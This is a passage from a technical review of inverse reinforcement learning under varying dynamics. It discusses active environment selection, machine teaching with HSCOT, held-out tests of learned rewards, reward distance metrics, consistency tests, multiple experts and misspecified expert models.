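The second test used mazes of 49 cells, with four movement actions and a waiting action. Waiting in any of three goal cells earned a reward. The learner could choose from 100 mazes with the same goals but different walls, ranging from nearly empty layouts to ones with long detours. In about a third of them, walls cut off every goal.

Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that a round-robin reached after 100, one from each maze. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection also beat the round-robin and environment design when the list had only 5 or 20 mazes, so its advantage does not depend on a long list.

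It often picked unsolvable mazes. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, an entropy-regularised expert chooses every action equally often, which shows that the reachable cells and actions are all worth the same. If waiting in one of those cells were worth 0.1 more than moving, an expert with λ = 0.05 would prefer waiting by odds of about 7 to 1, even on the last step. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and spends little time elsewhere, so the observer learns much less about the other cells.

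Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, write that unsolvable mazes yield no information, and their rule tends to avoid them because little reward can be lost when no goal can be reached. This is correct for an expert that always takes the best action and breaks ties in an unknown way, since any behaviour is then consistent with equal rewards, but it is too strong for an expert that chooses better actions more often, as in their own model. Still, the learner cannot tell from an unsolvable maze where the goals are or how much they are worth, so it needs solvable mazes as well.

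Real people may not behave like the simulated expert. Someone who can't find a way to the goal may stop or keep trying the same wall, and the fitted reward would then include a preference for that cell or move. Before relying on impossible tasks, one should check that the person treats the available actions as equal.

### Why skipping the warm-up worked

In both tests the learner did best with no warm-up, although the theory requires a very long one. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the loss on the training environments rose steadily with the share of the budget spent on the warm-up. Spending a third of the budget this way added about 15% to the loss, and spending half added less than 30%. When the warm-up took more than half, too few active rounds remained to correct the balance.

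Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection explores by itself at first. An environment that reveals an unexplored direction has a very large gain, so the rule picks it early even if the estimated reward is poor. The directions each environment can reveal do not depend on the reward, so the learner is right about them even with a poor estimate. The warm-up formula, however, has to cover the worst possible reward, for which the early estimates would be misleading.

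An offline version of the method helps show when the estimates matter. It selects all the environments in advance, as if the reward were zero everywhere and the expert acted at random. On the random problems, it did nearly as well as the online version, with a best loss of 12.64 on new environments compared with 12.40. In the mazes, it did worse than a round-robin. The expert heads straight for the goals in the mazes, so an agent acting at random poorly predicts which cells the demonstrations will cover.

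A short warm-up is still a reasonable precaution with a real expert, because the model describes the expert's behaviour only roughly. If there are more environments than demonstrations in the budget, the learner can't cycle through them all, so it makes more sense to start with active selection. When changing environments takes a lot of effort, the learner can also ask for several demonstrations per round. In theory, large batches don't worsen the rate, but with a small total budget they give the learner fewer chances to adjust its choice of environments.

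### A teacher who already knows the reward

A person who understands the task could also choose the environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies a teacher who knows the true reward weights and the dynamics of all the training environments, but not the environments where the agent will work. Besides giving demonstrations, the teacher can compare two trajectories, correct part of the agent's trajectory, or stop the agent before it does something bad.

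Each piece of feedback says that one trajectory is at least as good as another. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this is a linear constraint on the weights. The teacher's algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), selects feedback in three steps:

1. List every distinct constraint that any candidate feedback in any training environment could provide.
2. Repeatedly add the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments offer them all.
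3. Within those environments, repeatedly add the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining constraints.

The learner then fits a reward to the selected feedback. In the tests, the teacher had either 50 small grids or 50 mazes with lava, and 10 of the 50 were held out for evaluation. Regret measured how much worse the learned policy did on average than the best one. HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out grids with every type of feedback, and close to zero regret in the lava mazes. In both, regret was clearly higher when the same amount of feedback was chosen at random.

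When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of only 4.3 grids and 5.5 lava mazes. Random selection used slightly more, 5.2 and 7.1. Most of HSCOT's advantage must therefore come from which environments and feedback the teacher picked rather than from how many environments the learner saw.

The best type of feedback depends on the budget. With five pieces of feedback in one grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that the expert's actions are better than all the alternatives along the way. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it down most, because they can also rank two bad trajectories, which no optimal demonstration does. Emergency stops are usually weak, and HSCOT needed 12 lava mazes when it relied on them. But when feedback in the lava mazes was chosen at random, stops did better than comparisons, because stops tend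 to occur just before the agent enters the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch it.

The results are better than those of Villin and colleagues partly because the problem is easier. The learner estimates a few weights (four in the lava mazes) instead of a separate reward for every state and action. The feedback also contains no mistakes, which matters because a single wrong comparison could exclude the true reward. In the grids, the cells' features also changed between environments, so the same weights produced different rewards for the same cell, and the test does not isolate the effect of different dynamics.

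The algorithm also requires a teacher who can state the reward weights, and such a teacher could usually give them directly to the learner. HSCOT is therefore more useful as a benchmark for how little feedback would be enough if someone knew exactly what to show. A human expert who knows the goal but cannot put it into numbers can still apply the idea informally by picking situations that force different trade-offs. If the expert cannot identify those situations, the learner has to choose them based on its own uncertainty.

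## Testing the learned reward under unseen dynamics and finding the cause of failure

A reward can explain every demonstration and still lead an agent to act badly under new dynamics. The direct test is to train an agent on the learned reward in environments that were not used to fit it, and measure how much true value the agent loses. The experimenter can compute this loss in a simulation, where the true reward is known, but has to rely on the expert's choices when the expert is human.

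### A test procedure

1. Before fitting, set aside some environments and record how far each one is from the training environments.
2. Fit the reward in the training environments only, and settle all tuning there too, such as the number of features or the strength of a penalty.
3. In each held-out environment, train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with the same algorithm and the same number of steps. The loss is the difference between their true totals.
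4. Repeat this with several sets of demonstrations and several starting values for the reward.
5. Report the average loss and the worst loss at each distance, and the number of environments tested.

Training a policy on the true reward shows whether a failure comes from the learned reward or from the training algorithm. If that policy also does poorly, the problem is the algorithm.

Villin and colleagues measure the distance as the largest principal angle between the reward directions that matter in the new environment and those that the training environments jointly reveal. When this angle is zero, their bound on the loss that more demonstrations cannot remove is also zero. If the training environments pass the rank test, the angle is zero for every new environment, so it no longer separates easy tests from hard ones. The information gain from the previous section is then a better measure,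 because it is large when the new environment depends on directions that the data reveal only weakly.

An average can hide a very large loss in one environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore call a reward transferable to a set of environments only if the loss stays below a fixed limit in all of them. But the worst loss tends to grow with the number of environments tested, so a maximum over 1,000 environments can't be compared with a maximum over ten. A high percentile is easier to compare across tests of different sizes. The 1,000-environment test in the previous section ranks the methods by their worst loss but does not show how the loss grows with distance.

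### What to compare it with

The two-state example shows why several baselines are necessary. Suppose the observer knows the expert's exact policies under both reliable and reversed actions. In the held-out environment, the actions are reversed and fail 20% of the time, so "stay" leads to the other state with probability 0.8. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible total, including the bonus for randomness, is 12.3.

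| Learner | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pooled fit to both environments | 0 |
| One policy that copies the choices from both environments | 0.36 |
| Random choice of button | 0.36 |
| Policy copied from the reliable environment | 2.4 |
| IRL in the reliable environment, with v = 0 | 2.4 |
| IRL in the reliable environment, returning the earlier shaped reward | 10.0 |

The two IRL rewards learned from the reliable environment fit the same data perfectly, yet their losses differ by a factor of four. A single run of one-environment IRL is therefore a poor baseline, and the comparison should average over several starting values. All learners should also use the same class of rewards. In this example, a state-only reward learned from the reliable environment alone would reach zero loss, so pooling would not improve a learner restricted to state-only rewards.

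A single policy trained across dynamics is harder to beat when the environments require similar behaviour. Here they require pressing opposite buttons, so a policy that copies both experts does no better than chance. If a single policy matches the pooled fit in a held-out environment, that environment is a weak test of the reward. Running the policies from training there without retraining them, as Yu and colleagues did with PEMIRL, would also show how much the new dynamics matter.

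### What reward distances add

In a simulation, one can also compare the learned reward directly with the true one. Villin and colleagues report the distance up to a constant, which is the length of the difference between the two reward vectors after subtracting the best-fitting constant. If this distance is small, the learned reward is safe in every environment with the same states and actions, including untested ones.

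A large distance is harder to interpret because it can occur with or without a loss. When the target is the reliable two-state environment, shaping the true reward with a potential of 1 in state 1 produces a distance of 1.35 and no loss. Lowering the reward for state 1 by 1.35 produces the same distance, but the agent then prefers state 0 and loses 1.8.

Measuring the distance up to shaping in the target removes this ambiguity. The misleading example from the section on finite data, with β = 0.01, has a distance of 2 between the true and the negated reward if only constants are ignored. Ignoring shaping as well gives a different distance for each environment:

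| Environment | Distance up to shaping | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0 | 0 |
| Second training environment | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| New environment | 1.51 | 4.81 |

The relevant distance is therefore the one under the target's dynamics, because a small distance under the training dynamics shows only that the reward fits the demonstrations.

EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares rewards after removing shaping terms that depend on the state the agent actually reaches. These terms leave the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. A reward of the form r(s,a) can contain such a term only if the term is constant, so for these rewards EPIC is close to the distance up to a constant. STARC metrics, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses, remove the shaping terms of a particular environment,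 so one should compute them with the target's dynamics.

Both measures are also unaffected by the scale of the reward. Scale doesn't matter for an agent that always takes the best action, but doubling every reward makes an entropy-regularised agent behave as if λ had halved. And no distance accounts for whether the agent will visit the states where the rewards differ. In the sepsis simulation of Hao and colleagues, reward error was a poor guide to policy quality. Distances can therefore usefully supplement the loss but cannot replace it.

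### When nobody knows the true reward

With a real expert, the observer can record demonstrations in the held-out environment and check how well the learned reward predicts them. The natural score is the average negative log probability of the expert's actions. Random choice gives an upper benchmark for this score, and the expert's own action frequencies give a lower one.

In the held-out environment above, the expert heads for state 1 with probability 0.63. The pooled reward scores 0.66 per decision, random choice 0.69 and the shaped reward 8.8. Very few decisions are enough to reject the shaped reward, but it takes about 220 decisions to separate the pooled reward from random choice by two standard errors. It therefore makes sense to simulate choices under the competing rewards before recording any demonstrations, and to pick a held-out environment where those choices differ.

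The same score on the training demonstrations helps identify the cause of failure. If the pooled reward predicts these demonstrations clearly worse than the experts' own action frequencies do, at least one assumption is false or the optimiser has not converged. If it predicts them well but fails in the held-out environment, the data did not fully determine the reward or a false assumption distorted it.

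### A consistency test from the surplus equations

If no value functions solve the linear system behind the rank test, the experts may not share a reward. The strength of this check depends on the number of surplus equations, which can be deduced from the system of Rolland and colleagues. There are |S| × |A| equations, but the matrix has rank at most 2|S| − 1, so the experts' log probabilities must satisfy at least |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 restrictions, whatever the reward is. With 18 states and 5 actions, that is at least 55 restrictions. In the investment model, the system has 8,000 equations and rank 552, so 7,448 restrictions remain even though the reward is not identifiable.

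One environment provides no such test, because every policy that gives each action some probability is optimal for some reward.

Economists call these surplus equations overidentifying restrictions, and Lars Peter Hansen published a general test of them in 1982. Applying it here means fitting the two value functions by least squares, weighting the equations by how precisely the data determine each log probability. If the model is right and the samples are large, the remaining weighted error approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are restrictions. The approximation is poor for rare actions, where it is better to simulate experts from the fitted reward and measure the misfit they produce.

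The pair with reliable and reversed actions leaves only one restriction. The log odds of "stay" against "switch", summed over the two states, must be the same in both environments, because the value of future states cancels out and only the expert's preference between the buttons remains. If one expert dislikes pressing "switch" by 0.5 and the other does not mind, the sums are 1 and 0, and about 80 visits to each state in each environment are enough to separate them by two standard errors.

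Suppose instead that the expert in the reversed environment wants to be in state 0. This expert takes the same actions as one who wants state 1 in the reliable environment, so both sums are zero and the test doesn't detect that the two experts have opposite goals. A third environment would reveal the conflict. If an expert who wants state 1 also demonstrates with actions that fail 20% of the time, there are three restrictions, and no single reward fits all three experts.

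A large misfit counts against the shared-reward model, but a small one is weak support when the model places few restrictions on the data. A misfit also doesn't show which assumption failed, since wrong dynamics can produce one as easily as different goals. With enough data, any simple model of a person will fail the test, so the size of the misfit matters more than its statistical significance. Leaving out one environment at a time, and then one expert at a time, helps locate the source of the misfit.

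### Experts who want different things

If each environment has its own expert, differences in goals can't be told apart from differences in dynamics. The learned reward then typically scores particular actions higher for reasons nobody can explain. The best check is to record at least two people in every environment. If one person's demonstrations from all the environments fit a single reward but the pooled data do not, the people have different goals.

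Likmeta and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Multiple Experts and Non-Stationarity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group experts by intention, with a separate reward for each group, and also consider rewards that change over time. They apply their methods to highway driving, Twitter users and the release of water from Lake Como. At the lake, it can be hard to tell why behaviour changed. If the operator releases less water after a dry year, the operator's priorities may have changed, or the operator may have the same priorities but release less because inflows are low. A reward that varies over time can fit the change in either case, so an analyst should include inflows in the model before allowing the reward to change.

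Grouping assumes that each demonstration belongs to one intention. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) addresses demonstrations that several intentions share. For example, two drivers with different destinations may take the same first road, so that part of the route is no evidence of which one is driving.

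Sometimes the demonstrators' rewards differ only slightly and still have much in common. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) use a prior distribution to express beliefs about how closely the experts' tasks are related, which allows rewards to be similar without being equal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each teacher's reward is a random perturbation of an underlying one, and show that methods that match the teachers' average feature totals lead to approximately optimal policies.

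That result concerns many teachers in the same decision problem. With one teacher per environment, each teacher's perturbation affects all the data from that environment, and recording the teacher for longer does not average it out. Recording ten drivers for an hour each on both roads is therefore more useful than recording two drivers for ten hours, one on each road.

### A wrong model of how the expert chooses

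An observer who assumes the wrong λ learns a reward of the wrong scale. If the expert's λ is 0.5 in every environment and the observer assumes 1, the learned reward is twice the true one. An agent trained on it with λ = 1 behaves exactly like the expert. Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in λ.

A λ that varies between environments does more damage. Suppose the expert is twice as careful in the reversed environment, with λ = 0.5 there and 1 in the reliable one, while the observer assumes 1 in both. One reward fits both policies perfectly. It gives state 1 a bonus of 1.5 and adds a spurious preference of 0.45 for the buttons that lead to state 1 when actions are reversed. This problem is realistic because people often concentrate harder when conditions are difficult.

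The published error bounds rest on different assumptions about expert errors. Villin and colleagues assume that a single, slightly wrong reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The expert's loss is then added to the usual error, so the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let each expert deviate separately, so similar environments amplify the extra error, because an inconsistency between experts looks like information about the reward.

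The more favourable bound also holds only if the two rewards differ by at most 1/R, where R grows with the square of the demonstrations' length. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, R is about 202,000, so the reward vectors can differ by at most about five millionths, while the true vector has length at most 1. Real experts will rarely meet this condition, although the bound may still describe the right pattern.

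Errors in the discount factor can be much worse in theory. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a model of the expert robust to an error if the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one. It proves that if potential shaping does not change the behaviour a model predicts, the model is not robust to any error in the discount factor, except under trivial dynamics. A similar theorem covers errors in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error instead and find that IRL is highly sensitive to mistakes in the model of the expert as a whole, not only in its parameters.

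Suppose that in the reliable two-state environment the true discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.8. The observer can choose any value function, and picks one that is 9 lower in state 1 than in state 0. The resulting reward fits the demonstrations perfectly under the assumed discount factor. But an agent trained on it with the correct factor of 0.9 presses the buttons at random, even though the dynamics have not changed. If the chosen value function is instead 19 lower in state 1, the agent heads for state 0. The agent fails because the error of 0.1 in the discount factor multiplies the arbitrary part of the reward, which can be of any size.

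Pooling removes most of that freedom. With exact policies from the reliable and reversed environments, the same mistake produces a bonus of 1.125 for state 1 instead of 1, and no preference between the buttons. This is only one example, and environments that barely pass the rank test leave more room for error, but it suggests that the worst-case theorems for a single environment are too pessimistic for a pooled fit.

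People may not have a fixed discount factor. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, behavioural research suggests that humans discount hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about short delays. They are also often sensitive to risk, while most IRL assumes that they are not. This is a problem for experiments that create a second environment by making actions less reliable, because a cautious person will avoid places where a failed move would have bad consequences, and the fitted reward may then penalize the places themselves.

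To check whether the choice of expert model matters, one can fit the reward under several plausible values of λ and the discount factor, and under a risk-averse model, then train a policy on each result. If the policies agree in the target, the choice of model is harmless there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan in which the error in the reward fell as the model of the expert became more accurate. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour does not solve the problem, since Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations always admits degenerate solutions.

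### Mistaken beliefs about the dynamics

An expert can also choose sensibly but be mistaken about the dynamics. Suppose the controls are fully reversed, but the expert thinks that each press still works the old way one time in five. The expert then heads for state 1 with probability 0.63 instead of 0.71. A single reward again perfectly fits both this behaviour and correct behaviour in the reliable environment. That reward has a bonus of 0.8 for state 1 and a preference of 0.18 for the buttons that used to lead there.

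As with the expert who kept the old habits, the fit doesn't show that the expert is still learning, but changes in behavior over time often do. Such an expert will behave differently in the first and last demonstrations from an environment, so the observer should fit the two sets separately. If the results differ, the expert needs more practice.

If the demonstrator cannot practise, the observer can model how the demonstrator learns. *Accounting For Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* finds that, in some small examples, a demonstrator who is still learning reveals more about their reward than a demonstrator whose behaviour is stationary. This makes sense because changing beliefs act like changing dynamics, so the observer sees the same person pursue the same reward under different expectations. However, the observer must know roughly what those expectations were, and the paper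 also finds that a wrong model of the learning can lead to poor inference.

### States that no demonstration reaches

The learned reward may also fail because the new agent visits states that no expert visited. In that case, fits from different starting values agree on the training data but produce different policies under the target dynamics. One can check this by running the new policy and measuring how much of its time it spends on states and actions with few or no demonstrations.

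Starting values matter because a room that is closed in every training environment keeps its initial reward throughout fitting. If that reward is zero and every other reward is negative, for example because it penalizes time or fuel use, the closed room has the highest reward in the building. An agent will then go straight to it once the door is open.

The best solution is to give the expert access to the room. If the expert could enter but chooses not to, someone can start a few demonstrations inside. Less skilled demonstrators can also help because they visit states that a skilled one avoids. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) considers several such demonstrators alongside an optimal one, and finds that they can significantly shrink the set of compatible rewards if the observer knows how suboptimal each one is.

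Other kinds of feedback can fill the gaps without new demonstrations. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate model of how people produce each type. The resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment than those trained on a single type of feedback, although the feedback was simulated. The method also estimates how uncertain each reward is, and an agent could use that estimate as a warning before it enters an unfamiliar room.

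### Evidence beyond simulated experts

Rolland and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues used simulated experts that follow the model the observer assumes. These experiments test the mathematics and the algorithms, but not whether people behave that way. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans do not follow the idealised model, and they leave open whether the other forms of randomness their results allow capture real behaviour any better.

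The applications by Likmeta and colleagues are closer to practice because they use fixed data sets, with no further interaction with the environment. They are evidence that IRL can produce interpretable rewards from such data. But they address differences between experts and changes in the reward over time, so they do not show whether a reward learned under several dynamics predicts behaviour under new ones.

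Economists have worked with field data for much longer. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe a person who weighs current payoffs against future ones, with random influences on each choice. The common version leads to the same formula as the entropy-regularised expert. A well-known example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, should replace its bus engines. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the unknown reward is made up of the costs of replacing an engine and running an old one.

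Buses on different routes could serve as different environments, since some gather miles faster than others. But the rank condition suggests that varying the route leaves some rewards indistinguishable. If a potential rises linearly with mileage, a faster route changes its shaping term only by a constant, which a suitable constant in the potential can cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, and apart from effects at the highest mileage in the model, no number of routes can therefore rule out a reward that adds 0.1x for running an engine with mileage x and x for replacing it. The analyst can exclude this reward by assuming, as Rust did, that a replacement costs the same at any mileage. With only two actions, two routes also provide very few restrictions for testing whether the costs are the same across routes. A third route adds one restriction for each level of mileage.

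Policy changes are another source of varying dynamics. Rolland and colleagues point out that predicting the effect of a tax on financial transactions requires knowing investors' preferences. They also note that a single expert in a changing environment can provide the necessary variation, as long as the expert adapts and the reward stays the same. But when a new rule is announced in advance, investors who expect it already plan for it, so their behaviour before the change is not what would be optimal if the old dynamics continued forever.

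A driving simulator would allow a cleaner test with people. The experimenter could record the same drivers on dry, wet and icy roads after enough practice on each. One reward per driver, fitted to the dry-road and icy-road data, would then be used to predict that driver's choices on the wet road. Comparing these predictions with those from a reward fitted to the dry-road data alone would measure how much the icy-road data helps. Repeating the test with a heavily loaded car would show whether the reward also transfers to a kind of change that the training data did not include.
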